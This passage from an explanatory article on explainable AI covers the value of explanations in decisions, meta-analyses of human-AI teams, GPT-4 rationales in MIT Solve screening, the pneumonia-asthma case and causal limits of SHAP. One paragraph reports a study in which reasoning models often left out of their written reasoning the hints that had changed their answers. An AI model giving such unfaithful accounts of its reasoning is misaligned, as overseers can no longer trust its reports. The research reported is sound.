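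The human-complementary value accounts for what people already know. The researcher collects doctors' decisions on past cases, made without the explanation, and gives them to the ideal reasoner as information. The value is how much the reasoner's score rises when the inputs are added. For the doctor who misses half of the high-risk patients, the disease rate is 70% among the patients she biopsies and 30% among the rest. An ideal reasoner who saw only her decisions would follow them and score 0.55. With the X-ray as well, the score would be 0.6, so the complementary value is 0.05.

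Measuring the behavioural value does require an experiment, in which some doctors get the explanation and others get everything except the explanation. If their average scores were 0.57 and 0.55 respectively, the behavioural value would be 0.02. That is 40% of the 0.05 that was available, although it is small on a scale that runs to 1.

In a blog post on an earlier version of the paper, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman recommends checking the theoretical value, then the complementary value, and running a user study only if both are high. The researcher then compares the behavioural value with both, because a result near zero means something different when the available gain was 0.1 than when it was 0.001.

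The behavioural value can be negative, since an explanation may mislead people. It can also exceed the theoretical value. A doctor who biopsies everyone scores 0.4, and if an explanation raises her score to 0.6, she gains twice the theoretical value. This can happen only when people do worse than the best fixed action, as the fraud analysts did on accuracy.

The complementary value has a weakness as a screening test, because it measures the information in people's judgements and not how well they act on it. Suppose a doctor writes down "30%" for patients whose true risk is 70% and "5%" for those at 10%. She never orders a biopsy and scores 0.5. Her numbers separate the two groups perfectly, so the complementary value of the X-ray is zero, yet she would gain 0.1 by learning that her estimates run low. A low complementary value shows that getting more information from the X-ray would help little,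 but the doctor may still need help of another kind.

An experiment also has to tell participants how their decisions will be scored and how common the disease is. Hullman says many user studies leave this out, or give people one scoring rule and analyse the results with another. If doctors think a missed disease is much worse than a needless biopsy, and the researchers count only accuracy, sensible decisions will look like errors. The first fraud experiment had a similar flaw, because its share of fraud was unrealistic.

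### Chest X-rays and house prices

For their medical demonstration, Guo and colleagues used MIMIC-CXR, a research collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. They identified cardiac dysfunction from two blood tests with age-dependent cutoffs, trained a model to predict it from the X-ray, and produced several explanations for each prediction. LIME and SHAP marked the regions of the image that mattered most. Example-based explanations showed the most similar X-ray with the same predicted result and the most similar one with the opposite result.

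Using the case information could raise the average score by about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the baseline without it. The absolute figure is safer to quote because adding 1 to every score would change no decision and leave the gain at 0.12, but would reduce the percentage from 25% to about 8%.

The example-based explanations carried more information than LIME or SHAP for an ideal reasoner who saw only the explanation. This ranking matters little to a radiologist who studies the image for ten minutes, but more to someone who only glances at the explanation beside it.

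The best score an ideal reasoner could achieve from images is hard to estimate because no two X-rays are alike. A naive calculation would let the reasoner memorise the diagnosis for each image and score perfectly. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases, using as many groups as they can without the score falling noticeably on cases they had set aside. Grouping discards detail, so the result is an upper limit only for someone who sees only the grouped information, and a radiologist looking at the original image might exceed it. The ranking of explanations could also partly reflect how much detail each kind lost in the grouping.

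The researchers produced the human decisions in this demonstration by applying a rule to eight findings from the radiologists' reports, such as an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs. They didn't record doctors choosing whether to biopsy. A complementary value calculated from these decisions therefore measures both what the radiologists missed and what the rule failed to extract from their reports. Doctors also rarely biopsy the heart on the basis of a chest X-ray, so the figures illustrate the method but are weak evidence about clinical practice.

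An earlier version of the paper applied the calculation to house prices in Ames, Iowa. Knowing a house's year of construction, number of bedrooms and exterior material cut an ideal reasoner's average error by 24.2 percentage points compared with knowing only the general spread of prices. If the reasoner already had a person's price estimate, the same three facts cut the error by only 9 points. Anyone planning an experiment on this task who looked only at the first number would expect far too much of an explanation. The person's estimates were simulated too, with a formula that added up the three facts. Another demonstration, on detecting whether a language model had been trained on toxic text, used a second language model in place of the human auditor. Such simulations can show that the arithmetic works, but not how a person would react to an explanation.

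*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment with real people. It adapts SHAP to show what the human is likely to be missing. The adapted version, ILIV-SHAP, divides up the improvement that the prediction could bring to decisions people had already made without it, rather than the prediction itself. Crowd workers who saw both SHAP and ILIV-SHAP explanations improved more on their unaided decisions than those who saw SHAP alone or no explanation. They also improved more when the model held more of the information that people lacked.

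This is better evidence for the framework than any of the simulations, because the researchers used the calculation to design an explanation, which then helped. The method still needs testing on professionals. It also requires past human decisions with known outcomes, which a bank may have but a hospital with a new model may not.

### What hundreds of experiments found

The largest syntheses of experiments on people working with AI mostly don't measure behavioural value. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by the typical spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the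 better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23).

Neither result differed significantly between experiments that included explanations and those that didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the task. This goes a little further than their data, because the experiments being compared had different tasks and participants, and they say they had too few studies to detect whether explanations help with some types of AI and not others. The average also doesn't show how much there was to gain in each task.

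Whether the person or the AI was better to begin with did matter. One experiment in the sample used the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow the AI every time. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In terms of the biopsy example, they have the knowledge to compare with the model's output.

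Haag comes closer to measuring behavioural value by comparing AI advice with and without explanations. Adding explanations produced a small gain, and the type of explanation (feature attribution, counterfactual or examples) made no significant difference. In the X-ray demonstration, the types did differ in how much information they carried, so people may not be using the extra information. The tasks in the two analyses are too different to settle that.

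Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, offer another reason for the poor results. They reviewed the same 74 papers and found that a typical participant made about 30 decisions in one session, without practicing first or learning the right answers. Only ten of the studies had conditions with that feedback.

When people had explanations but no feedback, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, it seemed to do better (g = 0.30), but this estimate rests on only 24 effect sizes and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. The pattern does fit the framework. People without expertise learn from feedback how the inputs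 relate to the outcome, and an explanation is hard to use without that knowledge.

The newest synthesis looks more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find experiments with generative AI and extract their data. By late October 2026, the collection held 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As in the 2024 results, people with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but, in the 171 comparisons that included the AI working alone, did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, people gained more from AI when it provided an explanation (p = 0.002).

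That result compares people who had AI with people who didn't, so it doesn't isolate what the explanation contributed. It is one of many exploratory comparisons, with no correction for their number, and reported gains from AI were larger in smaller experiments. The collection also leaves out simple predictive models, such as those that score card payments or readmission risk. A language model's explanation may give the user new facts and arguments, in which case the garbling result doesn't apply. Such explanations may well help more than a bar chart of SHAP values, but testing this would require comparing the same AI with and without them.

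### Who decides what a missed disease costs?

The utility of 0.5 for leaving a patient alone is open to dispute. A patient who dreads surgery, a doctor who fears a lawsuit and an insurer would each choose a different number, and often nobody has written one down. If the utility is arbitrary, the value of an explanation seems arbitrary too.

Hullman concedes that the choice of a decision problem stays subjective, but replies that researchers can calculate values for a whole class of scoring rules instead of one. In the biopsy example, the score for leaving a patient alone is also the probability of disease above which a biopsy is worthwhile, so it is easy to vary:

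| Score for no biopsy | Best without the X-ray | Best with the X-ray | Value of the X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

Doctors who would order a biopsy at a 5% risk would biopsy both groups, so for them neither the X-ray nor any explanation of it has value. Doctors whose thresholds lie between 10% and 70% can gain from the X-ray, even if they disagree about how much. Guo, Wu and colleagues extend this kind of check to all proper scoring rules, which reward people for stating the probability they believe. If one source of information does at least as well as another under every such rule, a hospital can prefer it without first agreeing on how serious each kind of error is. Often neither source does, and the hospital then has to settle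 that question.

Varying the numbers doesn't help when people care about something the score leaves out. A reader of Hullman's blog post imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, she might enrol out of indignation. Her expected regret goes up, so the explanation did harm by the counsellor's measure, though she may have made an informed choice that she wanted. Another reader argued that doctors who are liable for their decisions may refuse to use a model they can't question, so an explanation could be worth having even if it lowers accuracy somewhat.

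Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the decision problem is misspecified. The earlier version of the paper gives the example of investing in a start-up with a disruptive idea, where past data may be a poor guide to what happens next. It leaves the value of explanations for such decisions to future work.

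## Screening proposals with written reasons from a language model

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social enterprises, receives thousands of applications a year and has to judge them on little evidence. Staff first read them all and remove the weak ones, usually about half, and then outside judges score the rest. Nobody knows at this stage which ventures will succeed, so there is no quick way to check whether a screener was right.

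In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4 could help with the first reading of proposals, and whether it helped more when it gave written reasons. These reasons are in ordinary prose and refer to the proposal, so they should be easier to follow than a SHAP chart. The reasons were persuasive, but they didn't improve the screeners' choices.

### The experiment

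The researchers randomly selected 48 of the 531 applications to a 2024 health challenge. Of the 228 people who screened them, 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, and 156 were students or recent graduates, though some press reports call all 228 experienced. Each person worked in two of three conditions: with no AI recommendation, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. The order was random, unlike in the fraud experiments. Screeners could always read the full application, and a timer counted down from two and a half minutes.

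A proposal to MIT Solve must meet all five of its criteria. Staff regard three as objective: the venture has at least a prototype, it addresses the challenge, and it depends on technology. They regard the other two as subjective: the application is complete and intelligible, and it is good enough to be worth an outside judge's time.

GPT-4 assessed each criterion separately, after reading one past application that had met it and one that had not. It wrote out its reasoning, then gave a probability that the proposal met the criterion. The researchers counted any probability below 75% as a failure, a cut-off they call somewhat arbitrary, and had instructed the model not to pass anything doubtful. As a result, it passed only 20 of the 48 proposals (42%), while screeners without its help passed proposals 68% of the time.

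### Where the rationale changed decisions

The table shows how often screeners made the same choice as GPT-4, whether or not they could see its recommendation.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (20 proposals) | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on objective criteria (11) | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on subjective criteria (17) | 24% | 44% | 56% |

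The recommendation alone strongly influenced people's decisions. Adding the rationale made no detectable difference in the first two rows, but it raised agreement with subjective rejections by another 12 percentage points (p = 0.006). The effects on rejections were similar for MIT Solve's own people and for the students, so knowing the field did not visibly reduce the model's influence.

Agreement with the model doesn't show that a screener made a good decision, especially since the researchers had set the model up to be strict. However, the screeners may have been too lenient before. They said in interviews that they tend to give applicants the benefit of the doubt, and MIT Solve can send only a limited number of proposals to its judges.

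### Which rejections were mistakes

Lane and colleagues measured quality using scores from MIT Solve judges, each of whom rated six of the 48 proposals. Without AI, the proposals that screeners passed scored 0.15 points higher for innovativeness than those they rejected, on a scale where the average was about 3.7. The gap grew to 0.37 with the recommendation alone and 0.31 with the rationale. For feasibility, the gap was 0.26 without AI, 0.42 with the recommendation alone and 0.44 with the rationale. The model's advice therefore helped screeners pick better proposals. Lane and colleagues conclude that the recommendation worked better without the rationale, but the differences between those two conditions are small enough to be due to chance.

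Later versions of the paper differ on which kinds of AI help improved screening. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that AI recommendations improved on unaided screening with or without rationales, and that the rationales added no quality. A newer version, quoted in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), finds an improvement only from recommendations without rationales. According to Okoone, a consultancy that summarised the research, the benchmark was a panel of four experts, and rationales led screeners to pass fewer weak proposals but reject substantially more good ones. In all versions, rationales increased compliance without improving decisions, so their behavioural value was about zero or negative.

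Charles Ayoubi, a co-author, reports in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* how often evaluators overrode the model when it rejected a proposal that the experts rated highly. They did so 80% of the time if they saw only the recommendation, and 40% if they also saw the rationale.

That figure probably rests on very few proposals. Across all 28 proposals that GPT-4 rejected, screeners overrode it 40% of the time without a rationale and 35% with one. A 40-point drop on the good proposals fits an overall drop of only 5 points if about an eighth of the 28, or three or four proposals, were good. If more were good, screeners must have overridden correct rejections more often when they saw rationales, which contradicts Okoone's account. Three or four badly judged rationales could therefore have caused most of the drop, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

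### Why a fluent reason is hard to resist

A screener can check a claim that a team has no prototype by looking up the team's answer about its stage of development, but can't look up whether a proposal "lacks a clear path to impact". To disagree with the second claim, the screener has to construct a counter-argument, while agreeing takes no work because the justification is already written. This may be why the rationales changed decisions only on subjective rejections.

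The researchers' own analysis supports this. Screeners followed the model more when its text was more persuasive and when its verdicts on the different criteria were consistent, so they seem to have used coherence as a shortcut. Coherence is a poor shortcut here because the same model wrote all five assessments from the same application, which makes their agreement much weaker evidence than agreement among five colleagues. The newer version of the paper, as Wright quotes it, describes rationales as "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

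The time limit may have made this worse. A 200-word rationale takes most of a minute to read, yet screeners spent about as long on each proposal with rationales as without them, so any time they spent reading the rationale must have come from something else, most likely reading the application. Lane and colleagues also found that screeners who clicked around the screen more were more likely to override objective rejections when they had a rationale. This is only a predictive association, since screeners who already disagreed with the model had more reason to click around.

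Advice without reasons also has drawbacks. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked hard questions, chosen so that the AI would be wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but those with AI available almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Removing the rationale from a screening tool would not fix this problem.

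### Plausible, checkable or faithful

Suppose GPT-4 recommends rejecting an app that reminds tuberculosis patients to take their medicine. It could give any of these reasons:

- "The proposal does not show how it would achieve lasting change." This sounds plausible, and it would sound plausible about almost any young venture.
- "The applicants state that nobody uses the app yet." A screener can check this against the form in a few seconds.
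- "The same application in more polished English would have passed." This is faithful if it correctly reports what drove the model's answer, and the way to find out is to polish the English and run the model again.

A checkable reason is the most useful kind for a screener with two minutes, though it can be true without having influenced the model's answer. When MIT Solve decides whether to use the model at all, it needs faithful reasons, which show what did influence the answer. A faithful reason can be terrible, as in the example, and then the staff badly need to know it.

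Lane and colleagues say that their rationales were not a record of how GPT-4 reached its decision. The reasoning did have some influence, because the model wrote it before giving a probability, and each word it produces affects the next. But the 75% cut-off was applied afterwards. A proposal with a 70% chance of meeting a criterion counted as a failure, although the model's estimate made it more likely than not to meet it. The cut-off is then a large part of the real reason for the rejection.

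Researchers can test whether a model's written reasons are faithful by adding something to the prompt that may change its answer, then checking whether the reasons include it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages may no longer hold, but anyone can repeat the test on a current model. MIT Solve could add a famous university's name to an application, see whether the verdict changes and, if it does, check whether the rationale includes the name as a reason.

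### Plain wording doesn't solve it

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to write neutrally. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) compared neutral, somewhat persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations with a prediction alone. In the study, 320 online participants judged whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o made the predictions and was right roughly 70% of the time.

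Accuracy was about the same in every condition. Only the neutral explanations clearly increased reliance on the model. The extremely persuasive ones seem to have put some people off. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance came on questions where the model was wrong, which would explain why relying more on a fairly good model didn't make people more accurate. The participants were lay people with little at stake, though they learned after each answer whether they had been right.

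Another study shows how easily findings in this field can be overstated. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when it explained its answers and 37.5% when it gave only its confidence. The first version of their paper called this a "Persuasion Paradox". The revised version reports that error-catching did not differ significantly across the four kinds of support (p = .055) and concludes that no single kind works for every task.

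Sources and visible mistakes appear to help more than tone does. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people a language model's answers to factual questions. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. A developer who has a second model tidy inconsistencies out of the explanations may therefore remove one of the few warnings that users notice.

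### Written reasons that helped

Some designs do better, such as the one in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025), which starts from the idea that people want to know why the AI's choice differs from their own. The system predicts what a person would probably choose. If that differs from the AI's choice, the explanation addresses the difference instead of only justifying the AI's choice. A screener might read, "The five partner hospitals may suggest that this service is running, but the applicants list them as planned partners."

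In an experiment with 628 people, those who received such explanations became better at making the decisions on their own than those who received ordinary one-sided ones, without losing accuracy while using the AI. Because the gain was in skill, the design suits people who will see many similar cases, as MIT Solve's staff do. The design also depends on the AI being right. If the screener's first impression is correct, an explanation aimed at her supposed misconception could be unusually effective at making her abandon that impression.

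*Evaluating the False Trust* (2026) found that only arguments for and against a model's answer helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. The model's reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations made people accept its answers whether or not they were correct.

Written reasons can also explain a model well, which is a separate goal from improving decisions. Marusich and colleagues cite work by Martens and colleagues in which language models turned SHAP values into short stories. Readers understood the model's reasoning much better from the stories than from the raw values, but they agreed with its decisions no more or less often. A developer or an auditor may need only that understanding.

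### What to require of a rationale

MIT Solve later used an AI screening tool that gives each proposal a probability of passing and, according to MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*, sorts proposals into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review". Staff can then focus on the uncertain cases in the last category, much as the retailer's system sends only middling payments to its analysts. MIT Solve reports that in 2025 the tool halved the time needed for more than 2,900 applications, which would have taken over 190 hours by hand, without lowering the quality of evaluation. It also warns that persuasive rationales may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas with high potential.

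Saving some 95 hours matters a good deal to a small organisation, but wrongly rejecting a proposal is a more serious error than wrongly passing one. A judge can still reject a weak proposal that gets through, after spending some time on it, but a good proposal that a screener rejects is out of the competition. Written rationales at this stage should therefore focus on wrongful rejections, whereas a compliance department might reasonably worry more about what it lets through.

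For MIT Solve, a testable requirement might look like this:

- Every factual statement in a rationale links to the passage in the application that supports it.
- The screen shows the model's probability and the cut-off, so that a narrow failure looks like one.
- On whether a proposal deserves a judge's time, the rationale gives the strongest points for and against it.
- The text carries the label "reasons to consider", unless tests with altered applications have shown that it reports what drove the verdict.
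- Within two and a half minutes, screeners with the rationale rescue at least as many wrongly rejected proposals as screeners who see only the recommendation, and they pass no more weak ones.

Testing the last item requires many examples of the model's mistakes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of correct overrides from 60% to 50%, the researchers would need nearly 400 decisions in each group on proposals that the model wrongly rejected. If GPT-4 wrongly rejected only three or four of the 48 proposals, and about 21 screeners saw each one in each condition, the original experiment had well under 100 such decisions in each condition. MIT Solve would have to search its archive for good proposals that the model rejects and include many more of them in the test than screeners would normally see.

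## Pneumonia risk and asthma: prediction is not cause

GPT-4's rationales may have misdescribed how it reached its verdicts. But even when an explanation correctly describes how a model reached an accurate prediction, acting on it can be dangerous. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s pneumonia project, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) re-examined in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

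The project aimed to predict each pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor, and guessing gives 0.5. Another method in the project produced readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

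The rule matched the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital sent them home because of their low risk, they would miss the care that had lowered it.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have dealt with asthma, for instance by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they could not tell what else was wrong. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home too. The team therefore gave up the extra accuracy and chose logistic regression. The logistic regression model also associated asthma with lower risk, but this could be corrected by changing a single weight.

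### A model that doctors could edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on one of the project's datasets. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and had 46 inputs, such as age, blood tests and X-ray findings. The model, called a GA2M, adds up one curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

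Here y is death, g converts its probability to a scale on which the terms can be added, and β₀ sets the average. Each f is a graph that a doctor can inspect. On patients not used in training, the model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so making the model readable reduced accuracy very little.

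The graphs again showed asthma lowering the predicted risk. They also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering it, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these patterns too, but want someone to investigate before changing those terms in the model.

For asthma, they propose either setting the term to zero or having experts redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Both repairs are easy, but neither gives the hospital an asthma patient's actual risk of dying at home. Setting the term to zero gives her the same predicted risk as an otherwise identical patient without asthma, which may still be too low. Redrawing it requires experts to supply a number, because few asthma patients in the records went without intensive care. Deleting the input and retraining the model could be worse,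 since the model might then attribute part of asthma's apparent link to lower risk to related inputs such as wheezing.

The asthma term was easy to catch because doctors know that asthma doesn't protect people from pneumonia. Other patterns are harder to judge. The predicted risk jumps at about age 67, perhaps because retirement changes people's habits or insurance, and again at 86, perhaps because doctors treat the very old differently or because the model has fitted noise. Caruana and colleagues say that their model is readable but not causal, and that the graphs show such patterns but not their causes.

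### How asthma comes to look protective

In this invented example, nine in ten pneumonia patients with asthma go to intensive care, compared with one in ten of those without asthma.

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, intensive care | 900 | 54 | 6% |
| Asthma, ordinary care | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| No asthma, intensive care | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| No asthma, ordinary care | 9,000 | 1,080 | 12% |
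| **All with asthma** | 1,000 | 74 | 7.4% |
| **All without asthma** | 10,000 | 1,120 | 11.2% |

Asthma raises a pneumonia patient's risk of death, whether or not the patient receives intensive care. Intensive care lowers that risk for patients with and without asthma. Patients with asthma still die less often overall because most of them receive intensive care.

Suppose a model predicts whether a pneumonia patient will die, using only whether the patient has asthma. It gives asthma patients a risk of 7.4%, while the average for all patients is 10.9%, so SHAP reports "asthma: −3.5 points". This describes the model accurately, and it also holds for the patients as long as hospitals keep treating them as they do now. An insurer could use the model unchanged to forecast deaths. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the original pneumonia model correct for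 actuarial use but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

The same line would be a disastrous reason to withhold intensive care. If the hospital moved all 1,000 asthma patients to ordinary care, 200 of them would die instead of 74. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract about the case, says that asthmatics have less risk, "but only if we treat them quickly and aggressively".

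The doctor deciding on admission needs a different probability from the one the model estimates:

- Risk under the present mix of care: P(death | asthma) = 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 20% = 7.4%
- Risk if the hospital gives ordinary care: P(death | asthma, do(ordinary care)) = 20%

The "do" is standard notation in causal inference for setting a patient's care, as opposed to observing which care the patient happened to get. Intensive care lowers the risk by 14 percentage points for patients with asthma and by 8 for the others. If beds are scarce, patients with asthma should therefore come first, although the model ranks them as the safest.

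### Umbrellas and rain dances

Many decisions can be made without evidence about what causes the outcome. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares someone who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella with a policymaker in a drought who wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. The first person needs to know how likely rain is, while the policymaker needs to know whether the dance would cause it.

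They express the difference in a formula. Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct value of the action at a given outcome, so computing it requires a prediction of Y. The other term covers any change the action makes to the outcome, and estimating ∂Y/∂X₀ requires causal evidence. This causal term is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain, while the direct term is zero for a rain dance, which is worth nothing unless it brings rain.

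Kleinberg and colleagues' real example of an umbrella decision is hip and knee replacement. About 500,000 patients a year on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, have one of these operations, at roughly $15,000 each. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little for someone who dies within the year. The researchers predicted which patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery, leaving out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them. Overall, 4.2% of patients died in that period, but among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, about 44% did. (The text of a preliminary version gives 56%, which doesn't fit its statement that these patients account for a tenth of the futile operations.) A surgeon can use that prediction without knowing why a patient is likely to die.

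Even an umbrella decision depends on some causal knowledge, such as that umbrellas keep people dry or that new joints relieve pain. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the benefit as known, which is reasonable for a well-studied operation. The discharge nurse with the readmission model needs both a prediction of the risk and causal evidence that home visits work. "Lives alone" need not be a cause of readmission, as long as visits work about as well for people who live alone as for everyone else.

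Intensive care is closer to the rain dance, because doctors order intensive care to change the outcome that the model predicts. Past death rates include the effects of the care patients received at the time, so they can't show what would happen if a hospital changed that care.

### What SHAP values and counterfactuals leave out

A barometer helps forecast rain. If a weather model uses one, its SHAP output might include "low pressure reading: +30 points", and a counterfactual explanation might be that a higher reading would have led to a dry forecast. Anyone can check the counterfactual by typing a higher number into the model. Turning the barometer's needle by hand would change the forecast in the same way, but it would not stop the rain.

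*From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) compares counterfactuals in explainable AI with those in causal inference. Causal inference estimates how an intervention changes a measured outcome y. A counterfactual explanation describes how the model's prediction ŷ depends on its inputs x, and that relationship comes from correlations in the training data.

SHAP values are even further removed from real-world causes, because they don't show how the model's prediction would change if one input changed. This is why the discharge nurse couldn't get her counterfactual by subtraction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists misreadings that have appeared in published research, including the claim that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of that input's contribution.

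The opposite mistake is also possible, because an input with a small SHAP value may be a powerful cause. *FADO* (2026) gives an example from simulated data, in which an input that barely matters to the prediction has a large effect on the outcome. Something similar could happen with a model that has a patient's lung function as an input. Smoking might get a small SHAP value, although it damaged the lungs and quitting would help.

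Researchers have to add assumptions to turn an attribution into a causal claim. They usually do this by drawing a causal graph, with arrows showing which variables affect which. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work by Janzing and colleagues shows that some attributions have a causal meaning if the graph is correct and the model approximates the data well. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines when a model's response to a changed input reveals a direct cause, and finds that unobserved variables limit this interpretation.

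*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) shows how much a causal graph can change an explanation. Ordinary models that predicted an outcome called "energy" relied heavily on a personnel variable, which had no causal link to energy but was correlated with size. When the researchers trained the models to follow a causal graph, personnel disappeared from the SHAP chart. The new chart is easier to act on, but it is only as reliable as the graph, which SHAP can't check.

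With the invented pneumonia records, an analyst can get the right answer by comparing patients who had the same kind of care. This works only if the records include everything that influenced both the choice of care and the chance of death. In real hospitals, the sickest patients are more likely to go to intensive care, which can make intensive care look harmful. The few asthma patients who stay on ordinary wards may be the mildest cases, so their 20% death rate may understate the danger for the rest. That rate is also uncertain by about 8 percentage points in either direction because it comes from only 100 patients.

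Randomly assigning care would remove the bias that comes from who gets which care, but Caruana and colleagues point out that doing so just to get cleaner data is usually unethical. No hospital could justify randomly denying asthma patients intensive care when its doctors believe it saves them. Trials are easier to defend when doctors don't know which option is better.

### What a refused customer can do with a counterfactual

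In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), the EU Court of Justice considered what a company must tell a person about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received even showed her to have very good credit standing.

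The Court held that people in her position can demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. For a credit profile like hers, the Austrian court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

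This right, which here applies to decisions made solely by automated means, is mainly meant to let people give their views and contest the result. A counterfactual is well suited to that. Suppose the agency tells a customer, "You would have been accepted if you had no unpaid bills on record instead of two." If the bills belong to someone with the same name, she can have the record corrected. If the agency says that an address in another district would have changed the result, she can argue that her district isn't evidence about her. Even a counterfactual about her date of birth, which she can't change, is useful because it shows her that her age counted against her.

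Counterfactuals are less reliable as advice on how to become a better credit risk. Suppose 12% of applicants without a savings account fail to pay their phone bills, compared with 5% of those who have one, and the operator refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 8%. The operator can then truthfully tell a refused customer, "With a savings account, you would have been accepted." If 1,000 refused customers each open an account and deposit one euro, the model predicts that 50 of them won't pay. But if the earlier account holders paid because they were careful with money, rather than because they had an account, about 120 won't. The operator loses money, some customers end up in debt, and the next version of the model will probably ignore savings accounts.

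Researchers use the term "recourse" for a person's ability to get a better decision by changing the inputs. *From What Ifs to Insights* cites Karimi and colleagues (2022) on the danger of recommending changes that have no causal effect. The customer may not mind such a recommendation if it is to open an account, since the account is free and she wants a phone, but she would mind if it were to move house. To be honest with her, the company would have to say that the change would have improved her score, but that it has no evidence the change would make her more likely to pay. To get that evidence, the company would need something like a trial in which it helps a random half of refused applicants make the change, gives contracts to everyone in both halves, and compares their payments.

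### Accurate models that harm patients

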